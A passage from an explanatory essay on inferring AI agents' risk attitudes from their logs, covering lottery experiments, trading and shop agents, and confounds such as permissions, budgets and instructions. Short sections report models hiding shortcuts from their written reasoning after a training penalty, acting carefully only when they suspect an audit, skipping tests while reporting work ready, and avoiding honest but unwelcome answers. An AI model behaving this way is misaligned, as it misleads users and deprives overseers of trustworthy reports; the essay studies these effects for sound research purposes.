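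Before training, the model chose the safe option, a stand-in for cooperating with humans, in 2.45% of the high-stakes cases. After training, the figure was between 46% and 67% for the three main methods. The change partly carried over to gambles over computing time, lives saved and money for a user. Larger and smaller models, and models from other companies, gave similar results.

It is impressive that the training carried over this far, especially since it had little effect on the model's general abilities. But a model that had fully learned the intended attitude would always have chosen the safe option. The best of these models still gambled in about a third of cases, so the training is not reliable enough to serve as a safeguard. The prizes were also imaginary, and a model might behave differently if it thought it could really get them.

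Whether a model's risk preference looks stable can also depend heavily on the assumed utility function, as untrained Qwen3-8B shows. Buchanan and Foster found it to be one of twelve risk-averse models, yet it nearly always gambled when the stakes were enormous. A CARA chooser with a noticeable dislike of everyday risks would not do that, because CARA utility has an upper limit. However, Qwen's β corresponds to a CRRA coefficient of about 0.6, and CRRA utility has no upper limit when the coefficient is below one, so a large enough prize can outweigh almost any odds. The model may therefore have had one consistent attitude in both tests, but the tests differ in so many other ways that this is only a possibility.

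### Choices that the model has to carry out

In most of these studies, nothing happens to the model after it chooses, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models do the tasks they picked. Economists similarly pay experimental subjects according to their choices, to give them a reason to choose what they really want. The models chose between tasks rather than gambles, so the study doesn't estimate risk aversion, but it does show that models can have other fairly stable preferences that might be mistaken for risk aversion.

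One of these was a dislike of tedium. In one experiment, models could do either a shorter or a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was dull, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. An agent with this tendency might buy the first refundable ticket it finds because comparing fares is dull, and it would look cautious in the log.

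Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. A model choosing between two otherwise similar questions would avoid the uncomfortable one about 86% of the time. An agent with this tendency might keep a user's existing insurance instead of explaining that it is bad value, which could look like risk aversion in a log.

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. Fish and colleagues found that risk preferences also became more consistent with capability, and that longer reasoning strengthened the link between models' survey answers and the advice they gave. This suggests that future agents will have more stable preferences to measure. But a model can be perfectly consistent within each kind of test and still have a different attitude to risk in each one, as Claude Opus 5's answers illustrate.

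A researcher could adapt this design to measure risk aversion with real consequences. For example, a model could choose between sorting 20 lists for certain and a coin flip between sorting none and sorting 40, and then have to do the resulting work. This would measure the model's attitude to risk over tedious work. The researcher would need a separate test to find out whether the model has the same attitude to the risk of losing a customer's money.

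### What this means for an agent's log

Models' answers to lottery questions don't predict the advice they give, which is a good argument for studying records of real work. If lottery answers did predict behavior elsewhere, a company could measure an agent once before deployment and would have little need to study its log. But the same finding makes it less likely that a single r describes the whole log. If a model's attitude to lotteries is unrelated to the advice it gives about careers, an r estimated from its travel bookings may not predict how it buys computing capacity either.

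The argument for logs is also less direct than it seems, because giving advice differs from acting autonomously. A user can ignore bad advice and the adviser commits no money, whereas an agent may have a fixed budget and make a payment it can't take back. None of these studies compares a model's answers to lottery or survey questions with how the same model spends a principal's money on its own. Lotteries could predict spending better than they predict advice, since lotteries and spending both involve definite sums.

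Users may also influence the results. Fish and colleagues found no clear sign that models gave riskier advice to more adventurous users, but their estimate of the user's effect was about 60% as large as that of the model's survey score, and too imprecise to rule out an equal effect. The finding therefore gives only limited support for treating the advice as the model's own. Agents that work for one principal for months have far more chance to learn what that principal wants.

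Even one model doing one task may not have a single r. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) describes a game in which 100 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, chose where to look for food while avoiding a predator. Their estimated risk preferences varied about half as much as those of the people who played. Random variation in the model's output and different experiences in the game could both contribute to this variation. A researcher who pools thousands of logged runs would get an average, and would have to check whether it described most of them.

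Companies also change the models behind their agents, sometimes to save money. In the large-lottery test, GPT-5.4 valued gambles at 35% less than they paid on average, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini valued them at only 6% less. A log that covers a switch between the two could show a sudden change in risk aversion even though the principal, tasks and instructions stayed the same.

A researcher should therefore start with a separate estimate for each model, type of task and size of stakes, rather than one coefficient for each agent. They can then check whether the ranges for r overlap and compare the result with what random choices would produce, as Barseghyan and colleagues did for insurance. Comparing how models rank across types of task requires fewer assumptions, but it needs more than two models. With two models and five types of task, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the same model would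 appear more cautious in all five by luck.

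## What an agent log records, and how to turn it into lotteries

An insurer's record of a deductible choice contains a price, a decision and any later claims. An agent's log is far longer, but few of its entries look like a choice between gambles. To estimate r for each kind of task, a researcher has to find the decisions that involved risk, then work out what the agent could gain or lose from each.

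### The fields of a log

DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day trading event in early 2026, produced an unusually complete log. Users funded 3,505 agents with real ether, a cryptocurrency, and the agents did all the ordinary buying and selling. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the records kept for each of 7.5 million calls to the model included the user's instructions and settings, the full prompt, the model's reasoning and tool call, the result of the validity checks, the agent's holdings and the final transaction. Logs of other agents have similar fields, often with gaps.

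An agent's instructions come from the company that runs it and from the user. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions Anthropic gave to a version of Claude that ran an office vending machine, which warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. This changes the lottery, because a loss that takes the balance below zero brings bankruptcy as well as the loss of the money. An agent that becomes careful as its money runs out may therefore be following the rules of its business, even if it has no dislike of risk.

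The context is everything else in the model's input, such as files, prices, account balances and notes from earlier work. It is the best evidence of what the agent could have known about the odds. It can also contain material that should have been removed. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted. A researcher who looked only at the current instructions would misunderstand nearly all of those trades.

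The log should also list the agent's tools and permissions, including any hard limits. In DX Terminal Pro, one setting guided how much the model spent, while a separate cap blocked any trade above a certain size. A trade well below the cap may reflect the agent's caution, but a trade at the cap gives only an upper limit on r, since the agent might have traded more without it.

Permission rules also affect how often an agent stops for approval. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) applied two such rules to the same recorded runs. In 21 ordinary runs on the messaging service Slack, one rule would have required approval 47 times and the other 34 times.

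The remaining fields are the reasoning text, the actions, their results and any interruptions. The agent may name a danger or an alternative in its reasoning text, but that text may not give the real reason for its choice. Results can help estimate the odds. If an agent restores a backup, something went wrong, and if a user refuses permission to delete a file, the deletion would have been a mistake. But many logs end before anyone discovers a bug or a bad purchase, and when a user interrupts, the log can't show what the agent would have done next.

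### What studies of real use have measured

Researchers and companies published several studies of working agents in 2025 and 2026, but none estimates a coefficient of risk aversion. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) comes closest, with an experiment that offered models contracts and asked them to estimate their own chances of success. Combining these estimates with each model's choices gave positive risk aversion for every model. A log would rarely contain such estimates unless someone designed the agent to record them.

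*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), the largest of the log studies, covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through Anthropic's public interface, along with sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Of the tool calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

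That still leaves about 8,000 irreversible actions, but it's unclear how many were risky choices. Anthropic could examine the calls only one at a time, so it couldn't tell whether an agent that deleted a database had backed it up a minute earlier. It also couldn't tell whether the trades in its sample were real or simulated. Claude labeled the calls, and it sometimes marked human involvement where there was none.

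Deciding which actions are irreversible is hard. In *Can You Undo It?*, draft labels for how easily an action could be undone matched the approved ratings for only 75 of 148 items. This matters for a risk estimate because the size of a loss depends largely on whether the action can be undone.

Claude Code's records link the steps of each session. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice of approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. These figures break down the reasons for stopping, so they don't measure how often Claude asked before doing something dangerous. The default settings require the user to approve every action, so an agent that waits for permission under them has not chosen to be careful. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%.

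Agents also ask for reasons other than avoiding blame for a bad action. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, one model ended 38 of 240 runs with a question. After receiving explicit approval each time, the model went ahead in only 29 of the 38 cases and requested something further in four others. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five autonomous research projects in which the agents never asked for permission, though each paid about $2 for one critique of its work. This precaution has a clear price, but because all five agents bought exactly one critique, there is no variation from which to estimate how much they valued it.

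### Agents that handle money

Decisions in shops and markets have prices attached. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the vending-machine trial, in which the agent could send customers a payment link and collect their money before ordering. This protected it from customers who might not pay. However, the agent had to check with a person before every purchase it made, so the completed purchases partly reflect that person's judgment.

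One of its deals was almost a textbook gamble. A customer proposed fixing the January price of onions in advance, and the agent's AI manager suggested 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides settling any difference from the actual price. Suppliers' prices ran from $0.50 to $0.80, so at either end of that range one side would owe the other $60. We can calculate the payoffs from the terms, but nobody recorded how likely each price was. We also can't infer the manager's attitude to risk from its decision to cancel, because it did so after a member of staff pointed out that American law bans onion futures.

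Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in that trial, later opened a San Francisco store run by an agent called Luna. NDTV's *Andon Market* reports that Luna received a corporate card with $100,000, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. Each order is a bet on demand. A large order of candles could come from a taste for risk or from a belief that San Franciscans would buy them.

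Negotiations contain risky choices too. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' belongings and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market, without exchanging the goods, to compare models. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 was the seller and $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was. Haiku may have accepted the lower price to avoid losing the sale, or it may have been worse at bargaining. A seller who turns down an offer and waits for a better one takes a risk, as a *Deal or No Deal* contestant does by refusing the banker's offer, but the seller has no list of the possible outcomes.

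Trading agents leave the most detailed records, though *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found that the vast majority of cryptocurrency products sold as investment "agents" do not trade autonomously. Barton and colleagues' production study includes a second group of agents that did trade autonomously, from June to August 2026. Most of these accounts traded imaginary money at live prices. Their median leverage, the size of a position relative to the money backing it, was 5.0 in both calm and volatile markets.

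A researcher who tried to estimate r from these positions would get strange results. For a CARA trader facing roughly bell-shaped returns, the ideal position is

q = m/(rσ²)

where m is the expected return per dollar and σ is its standard deviation. Between the calmest and wildest sixths of the trades, σ rose 5.7-fold and the median position grew from $3,500 to $5,000. If the agents expected the same return in both, the implied r is 46 times lower in the wild markets. Barton and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that leverage mostly followed the risk setting that each user had chosen.

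In 45% of the turns in which they opened a trade, agents stated how far the price could move before they lost the money backing the position, but doing so made little difference to the size of the trade. So even when the log contains the size of a possible loss, we can't assume that the loss affected the decision.

### Price, loss and probability

Several ordinary actions resemble insurance or bets. A log typically supplies these parts of the lottery:

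| Action | Price | Loss | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a backup | Usually, from storage and computing charges | Which files, but seldom their value | No, except from past failures |
| Testing before release | Computing cost and time | Rarely | Partly, from how often past tests failed |
| Asking before deleting | The delay, but not the user's annoyance | Which files, but seldom their value | Partly, from how often users said no |
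| Buying a refundable fare | Yes, if the search returned both fares | Yes, the cost of the cheaper ticket | No, except from past cancellations |
| Sizing a trade | Fees | Yes, if the agent set an exit price | At best, the agent's stated confidence |

The refundable fare is one of the easier choices to turn into a lottery, but the break-even point is still easy to get wrong. Suppose a search returns a $200 nonrefundable ticket and a refundable one for $260. A cancellation refunds the full $260, including the extra $60, so the refundable ticket is cheaper on average if the chance of cancellation is above 23% (60/260). A researcher who assumed the extra $60 was never refunded would put the threshold at 30% (60/200) and mistake some risk-neutral agents for cautious ones.

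The published record of one trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains almost everything a researcher could want. The trade took place in Alpha Arena, a competition in which the company Nof1 gave each of six models $10,000 of real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* prints the model's reasoning, its order and parts of the prompt, but omits the standing instructions, which covered position size among other things. Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026, with orders to sell if the price rose to $111,000 or fell to $106,361. Before fees, it stood to gain $1,844 or lose $1,032. It gave its confidence as 0.72.

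The first column of results below shows the highest r at which this trade is better than no trade. The second uses the formula for the ideal bet from the section on betting markets, and gives the r at which Claude's chosen size is exactly right:

| Believed chance of reaching $111,000 | Highest r that allows the trade | r that makes the size ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.0011 | 0.00053 |
| 50% | 0.00041 | 0.00020 |
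| 40% | 0.00012 | 0.00006 |

Below about 36%, only a risk-loving trader would take the bet. Nof1 doesn't define the confidence score as the chance of reaching the target, so the first row is only a reasonable guess. The second column also assumes that Claude considered every possible bet size. In its reasoning, Claude mentions only one, 40% of its available cash at 20 times leverage, which comes to almost exactly 0.62 bitcoin. The r of 0.00053 is less precise than it looks because it depends on those two round numbers.

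A single trade is weak evidence of an agent's risk aversion, because a model can choose differently when it faces the same situation again. Barton and colleagues gave models the same saved market situations three times each, without the option of staying out. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of situations, and two Qwen models did so in roughly 90% to 95%. Final balances are also weak evidence. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that the Alpha Arena models finished with between $4,126 and $12,231, but balances also depend on luck and the quality of forecasts, so a cautious trader can lose as much as a bold one.

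### A $15 backup

Suppose a coding agent is about to reorganize a user's files. There is a 2% chance that this will destroy work that would cost $500 to replace, and a backup costs $15. Without the backup, the average loss is $10. An agent with CARA utility is indifferent when

exp(15r) = 0.02 exp(500r) + 0.98

The solution is about 0.0016, so an agent that makes the backup has an r of at least that, provided it believes the 2%. This is quite strong aversion. The same agent would refuse a coin flip that risked $450, whatever the prize. If it skips the backup, its r is at most 0.0016. The answer changes quickly with the agent's belief:

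| Believed chance of losing the files | What making the backup implies |
|---|---|
| 1% | r is at least 0.0039 |
| 2% | r is at least 0.0016 |
| 2.5% | r is at least 0.0007 |
| 3% | r is at least zero |
| 5% | r is at least −0.0023 |

An agent that believes the chance of loss is 3% need not be risk-averse to make the backup, since the backup then breaks even on average. Estimating the true rate from past work would take a lot of data. After 750 similar tasks with a loss rate of 2%, the margin of error is still about one percentage point. The agent's belief may also differ from the true rate.

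Cicchetti and Dubin studied a similar choice among telephone customers. According to Barseghyan and colleagues, insurance for the wiring cost about 45 cents a month and covered a 0.5% chance of a $55 repair, an expected loss of 27.5 cents. Under CARA, buying it implies an r of at least 0.017, ten times the figure for the backup, mainly because the stakes are so small. In their own model, Cicchetti and Dubin attributed many of the purchases to a liking for insurance itself, separate from risk aversion. Agents could have a similar tendency if they learned from careful programmers to back up files automatically. A researcher could check whether an agent still does so when backups are expensive or the files are worthless.

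If the user pays for the backup and would also bear the loss, the CARA calculation doesn't change, but r now describes how the agent treats someone else's money. Under CRRA, the researcher has to choose whose wealth to use. If the relevant wealth is a $1,000 task budget, the backup implies a coefficient of about 1.25, which would be ordinary for a person. The same backup implies a coefficient of about 31 if the wealth is a user's $20,000, and nearly 16,000, which would be absurd for a person, if it is a company's $10 million.

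The calculation changes if the $15 comes out of the agent's own budget and the $500 loss falls on the user. An agent that counts the user's loss at half its value needs an r of 0.0080 to justify the backup. One that ignores the loss would never make it, whatever its r. An agent that considers a dollar of harm to the user as bad as losing $1.50 from its budget will make the backup even if it isn't risk-averse. So we can't tell from this one choice whether an agent made the backup out of concern for the user or dislike of risk.

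When the backup takes time instead of money, the analyst has to put a dollar value on the time. Suppose it takes 15 minutes. At $60 an hour, the delay costs $15, as in the original problem. At $20 an hour it costs $5, less than the average loss, so even a mildly risk-loving agent would make the backup. At $100 an hour it costs $25, and making the backup implies an r of at least 0.0034. The log records the minutes, but the right hourly rate depends on whether the user is asleep or waiting to meet a deadline.

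### One decision or a series

Nearly all field studies of people treat each choice in isolation, an assumption that Barseghyan and colleagues call narrow bracketing. This assumption is more likely to mislead when applied to an agent's log, which contains long chains of connected actions. If one backup protects the files during five operations, each with a 2% chance of destroying them, the chance of losing the files without it is 9.6% and the average loss is $48. A risk-neutral agent would therefore pay $15 for the backup, but a researcher who counted only the next operation would infer an r of 0.0016 from that choice.

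The opposite case is an agent that makes ten backups for ten projects. If the risks are independent, CARA implies the same r whether the agent judges the backups one by one or all together. But suppose a single fault would destroy all ten projects. Together, the backups cost $150 and guard against a 2% chance of losing $5,000, so making them all implies an r of 0.00016, a tenth of the earlier figure.

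Claude's bitcoin trade has the same complication, because Claude already held a large position in XRP, another cryptocurrency. If the two positions were certain to succeed or fail together, with a 72% chance of success, the bitcoin trade would add to a risk Claude was already taking. The highest r compatible with the trade would then be about 0.0004 instead of 0.0011. Claude had planned to abandon the XRP position if bitcoin fell below $105,000, so it evidently treated the two as somewhat connected.

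### Options that leave no trace

Every estimate so far compares what the agent did with one alternative, and the result can depend on which alternative is used. In a stylized example from Barseghyan and colleagues, someone bets $10 on black at roulette. The bet looks risk-averse if the alternative was betting on a single number, which in their example loses less on average but is much riskier, and risk-loving if the alternative was not betting.

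An agent's log usually lists its tools, but a coding agent with a command line has many more options than that list shows, because it can write any program and combine its tools in any order. Instead of backing up all the files before reorganizing them, it could copy only the important ones, rehearse on a duplicate, ask the user or leave the job undone. Suppose copying only the most valuable files would cost $3 and reduce the possible loss from $500 to $100. An agent that considered this plan and still made the full backup paid another $12 to remove a 2% chance of losing $100, which implies an r of at least 0.032, twenty times the original figure. If the agent never thought of the cheaper plan, the original figure stands.

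The researcher therefore needs to know which options the agent considered (its consideration set), as with insurance customers. Sometimes the software around the model visibly narrows this set. Barton and colleagues' traders saw a short list of assets that had recently risen, fallen or traded the most, and 46.5% of their new positions were in assets on the list, compared with 8.9% if they had picked at random. The third-biggest riser, which was on the list, received about 1.75 times as many trades as the fourth, which was not. In settings like this, the researcher can reasonably give the displayed options more weight than the rest of the market.

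Reasoning text can contain options that are not in any tool list, but it includes only some of them. Before the bitcoin trade, Claude discussed each of the other five cryptocurrencies it could trade. Its reasoning did not include buying less bitcoin, the alternative that would have revealed the most about its caution.

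## Confounds that block identification in agent logs

The record of Claude's bitcoin trade doesn't include every option the agent considered or the true odds of every outcome. Even with a log that did, a researcher could get the agent's r wrong, because something other than risk aversion may have produced the same choices. Economists call such a cause a confound. Insurance and betting data have several, and agents' logs add more, since users, companies and software all affect what an agent does and which of its actions are recorded. A longer log would help with only some of these confounds.

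### Whose caution is it?

Suppose two AI agents book travel under a standing instruction to be careful with the company's money, and both buy a refundable fare for every trip. Without that instruction, one would still have bought those fares, while the other would have chosen the cheapest ticket. Their logs are identical, and an analyst could not tell them apart even with another million bookings under the same instruction.

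This doesn't matter to a company that only wants to predict next month's bookings under the same instruction, because it can estimate a single r for the agent and instruction together. But that r may be useless to another company that tells the same agent to save money.

The caution could also come from training or from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, memory, permissions and standing instructions. For example, the leverage that Barton and colleagues' trading agents used mostly followed the risk setting each user had chosen.

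An agent can learn a user's attitude to risk from past choices, without instructions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an agent to choose for them. They gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each person's choices and another copy the instructions. On 13 new pairs, the copy with the choices matched 74% of the person's own decisions, and the copy with the instructions matched 71%. Just two past choices were as useful as the instructions. An agent that can see a user's old bookings may therefore be imitating the user's attitude to risk.

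The match rates don't show how much of the agent's attitude came from the person, because some of the pairs had an obviously better option that almost anyone would take. When a person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. So if a habitually cautious user writes "take more risks", Claude may look bolder than GPT-5.4 even if the two would behave alike without a user.

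Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* discusses whose attitude to risk an agent should have. In its proxy model, the agent stands in for the user and should share their attitude. In its off-the-shelf tool model, the agent is more like a finished product, and users choose one that suits them. Developers also have an interest, because a reckless agent can expose them to legal, reputational and moral liability. The refundable fares could therefore reflect the user's risk aversion, the product's, or the developer's concern about liability.

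### Guessing when unsure

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know a fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), it reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These figures do not necessarily rank the models by boldness.

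Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining to answer scores zero. A CARA model guesses if its believed chance p of being right satisfies

p/(1 − p) > exp(r)

A risk-neutral model should therefore guess only when it thinks it has a better than even chance. Three very different models would all guess on questions where their real chance is 30%:

| Explanation | Believed chance of being right | Believed cost of a wrong answer | r per point |
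|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 60% | 1 point | 0 |
| Scoring incentives in training | 30% | Nothing | 0 |
| Appetite for risk | 30% | 1 point | Below −0.85 |

The scoring explanation applies if training rewarded right answers but scored wrong answers no lower than "I don't know". Guessing would then always have been the best policy, and the model may have kept the habit.

With more questions of the same kind, we could measure the guessing rate precisely and confirm that the guesses succeed 30% of the time. We still would not know whether the model wrongly believes they succeed 60% of the time. Racetrack bets pose the same problem, because mistaken beliefs about the odds and love of risk explain the same choices.

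The guessing rate also depends on what the model knows. Two models that are each unsure about 100 questions and guess on 50 of them are equally willing to guess, but their guessing rates can differ. If one gets 20 of its guesses right, it has 30 wrong answers among the 80 questions it did not answer correctly, a rate of 38%. If the other gets 40 right, it has 10 wrong answers among 60, a rate of 17%.

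An agent that fills in a customer's missing postcode instead of asking for it could have any of the three motives. Its log is harder to interpret than a test result because nobody has stated how much harm a wrong postcode would do.

### Which jobs the agent gets

People choose which jobs to give an agent, and some companies use software that routes each request to one of several models. If the dangerous jobs go to the model they trust most, comparing the models' logs can be badly misleading.

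Suppose a mistake costs $400 and a check that would catch it costs $20. A risk-neutral agent should check any job with more than a 5% chance of a mistake, while a cautious agent with an r of 0.003 should check any job above 2.7%. Suppose also that the risk-neutral agent is the better programmer and so gets harder jobs. Its chances of a mistake are spread evenly between zero and 10%, and the cautious agent's between zero and 5.3%. Each agent then checks half its jobs, and a researcher who cannot see how risky each job was will conclude that they are equally cautious.

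More logs from the same router would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong estimate. Recording the information the router had about each job would help, because the researcher could then compare similar jobs, but users also act on impressions they never write down.

The confound is hardest to handle when people choose an agent because of its attitude to risk. Under Rethink Priorities' off-the-shelf model, users are supposed to choose this way. A user who notices that an agent is careful may save the most delicate work for it. Another user may stop giving files to an agent that once deleted the wrong folder, so the log contains few later chances for that agent to be reckless. In that case the bold agents leave the data early, whereas on *Deal or No Deal* the cautious contestants did.

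### Actions that never reach the log

Permission limits can look like risk aversion in an agent's logs. Suppose two agents manage a company's files, and neither has ever deleted anything without a backup. One never would, and the other is stopped only by the permission system. If the system doesn't record blocked attempts, their logs are the same. Recording them may not be enough either, because an agent that can read its own permissions has no reason to attempt something it knows will fail. Collecting a longer log doesn't solve the problem, because it only adds more permitted actions.

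Human approval distorts the log in a different way, because it changes which actions are worth proposing. Suppose an agent can propose a change that has a 90% chance of saving $50 and a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Without a reviewer, the change loses $55 on average, and a CARA agent would make the change only if its r were below about −0.0018. If a reviewer approves every good change and stops nine out of ten bad ones, the proposal is worth $35 on average, so a risk-neutral agent that expects this reviewer should propose it.

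The agent looks reckless if judged by its proposals, one in ten of which would have been a disaster, but careful if judged by its completed changes, of which only about one in 90 goes wrong. This is a form of moral hazard, with the reviewer in the role of the insurer.

Supervision also varies between users. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code turn on full automatic approval more often than new ones. As users gain experience, more of the agent's risky actions will go through, and the agent will appear to become bolder even if the model has not changed.

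### Budgets that run out

A risk-neutral agent may seem risk-averse or risk-seeking because its budget is limited. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximize average total reward but have to stop if their budget reaches zero.

One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's satisfaction, measured in points. A satisfied user adds 10 points and a neutral one adds 1, while a dissatisfied user takes away 20 and a very dissatisfied one takes away 100. The user leaves if the total reaches zero. The assistant has three options:

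- It can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral.
- It can give a moderate answer, which has a 90% chance of satisfying the user and a 10% chance of dissatisfying them. This is worth 7 points on average.
- It can give a very detailed answer, which has a 95% chance of satisfying the user and a 5% chance of making them very dissatisfied. This is worth 4.5 points on average.

With plenty of points, the assistant should give the moderate answer. With 10 points and one reply left, it can lose at most those 10 points, so the detailed answer is worth 9 on average and the moderate one 8. With few points and a very long conversation ahead, it should ask for more detail, because if it lost the user early, it would miss all the later rewards.

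The objective is risk-neutral throughout, but a researcher who ignored the budget and assumed CARA would infer very different values of r:

| Situation | Best choice | Implied r per point |
|---|---|---|
| Few points, long conversation ahead | Ask for more detail | At least 0.083 |
| 10 points, one reply left | Very detailed answer | At most −0.019 |
| Plenty of points | Moderate answer | Between −0.019 and 0.083 |

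A risk-averse assistant whose user never leaves would also keep asking for more detail. Unlike most of the others, this confound may shrink as the log grows. If the log records the budget and the time remaining, the researcher can check whether the agent's choices change with them. The choices of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) and no budget limit would not change. The check can still fail if the agent is wrong about how long the task will last.

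Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a small game on several language models. The player starts with $1 and flips one of two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1, and the gold coin is equally likely to win or lose $10. Play stops if the money runs out, so a player with $1 can lose only that dollar. Over three rounds, starting with gold leaves the player with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for silver, assuming the best choices afterwards. Over ten rounds, starting with silver is better, with an average of $11 compared with $10 for gold.

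In the three-round game, the reasoning models OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold when they could think for as long as they needed, but silver when they were told to think briefly. The test was informal and the models are now old, but the result suggests another way to misread a log, because a company that limits an agent's thinking to save money could make the agent look more cautious.

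### What the agent writes down

An agent's written reasoning may name the danger the agent saw, but it is not a reliable way to settle these questions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that shows why. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

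Two coding agents might skip a slow test and write only that the change is ready. One expects the test to pass. The other thinks it may well fail, but has learned not to mention such doubts from training with a penalty like Google's. A researcher who assumes that a silent agent saw no danger will misjudge the second agent. More transcripts would not help, because the same training shaped all of them.

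An agent may also behave differently when it thinks someone is checking. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a limited amount of behavior may not be enough to identify the goals of an agent that can recognize an evaluation. If every logged task looks like an audit, an agent that is careful only when it suspects an audit will leave the same log as one that is always careful.

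### A thousand runs of one model

A company's 1,000 logged sessions may all come from a single model, whereas an insurer's 1,000 customers are 1,000 different people. All the sessions are useful for estimating how that model behaves, but they are much weaker evidence of how cautious AI agents are in general, because runs of the same model tend to make the same choices.

A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that a sample is worth:

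n/(1 + (m − 1)c)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per model, and c is the correlation between the choices of two runs of the same model. With ten models, 1,000 runs of each and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 runs carry about as much information as 99 independent ones. Adding more runs of the same ten models would barely raise that number. Different models may also share a scaffold, and a fault in it could make them all look reckless.

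A model update can also look like indifference. Suppose that half the sessions in a log end with a refundable fare. One model may be close to indifferent and choose more or less at random, or the company may have replaced a version that always bought refundable fares with one that never did. In the second case, an r estimated from the pooled log would describe neither version. If each session contains one booking and nobody recorded the version or the date, the log can't distinguish the two cases, however many sessions it contains. Sessions with five bookings each could, because a model choosing at random would make the same choice all five times in only one session out of 16, while either of the two versions would do so in every session.

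### Can behavior separate goals from mistakes?

Several of these confounds come from not knowing how an agent gets from its goals to its actions. Computer scientists study a general form of this problem. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to take the actions that earn the most reward, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the inverse method is closely related to the models economists use for sequences of choices, including the added-noise formula. In a study they describe, researchers applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travelers' preferences, which they used to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

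Most such methods assume that people choose well, apart from some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They describe behavior with three objects. The policy π lists what the agent does in every situation. The reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An explanation of the agent's behavior is any pair for which

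p(R) = π

Their theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes this equation true. To prove it, let p be a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. So even if we knew exactly what an agent would do in every situation, we could still claim that it loved risk, hated risk or cared only about the number of files it opened, if we also chose a suitable account of its mistakes.

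The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. They then construct three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any:

- The agent cares about nothing and just follows π.
- The agent gets a reward for doing whatever π prescribes, and takes it.
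- The agent gets a penalty for doing whatever π prescribes, and always chooses the worst action.

Any sensible explanation of an agent's choices, consisting of a planner p and a reward function R, has an almost equally simple reverse, −p and −R, that predicts the same choices. For example, an agent might insure its packages because it is risk-averse, but an agent that wants to lose money, loves risk and always picks the option it likes least would insure the same packages.

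Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable mistake, and that we cannot learn these from behavior alone. They also argue that the true explanation of human behavior is probably much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. They point out that people disagree about what is rational and that centuries of work have not produced a simple theory.

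That last argument is weaker than the theorem. The true explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce such complex behavior. The argument may also prove too much, since we could explain the history of the universe with a single law that exactly this history happens, and few people would give up on physics for that reason. But this reply doesn't rule out the reversed twin, which is still about as simple as the original.

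The theorem is less of a problem for estimating an agent's r than it sounds, because economists already assume that people prefer more money to less and usually choose what they prefer. Those assumptions rule out the absurd explanations and the twin, and few people would dispute them for an agent with a travel budget. But they don't distinguish an overconfident agent from a risk-loving one, because both want money and try to get it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests learning how an agent makes mistakes from tasks where the researcher already knows the reward.

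### What inverse reinforcement learning can recover

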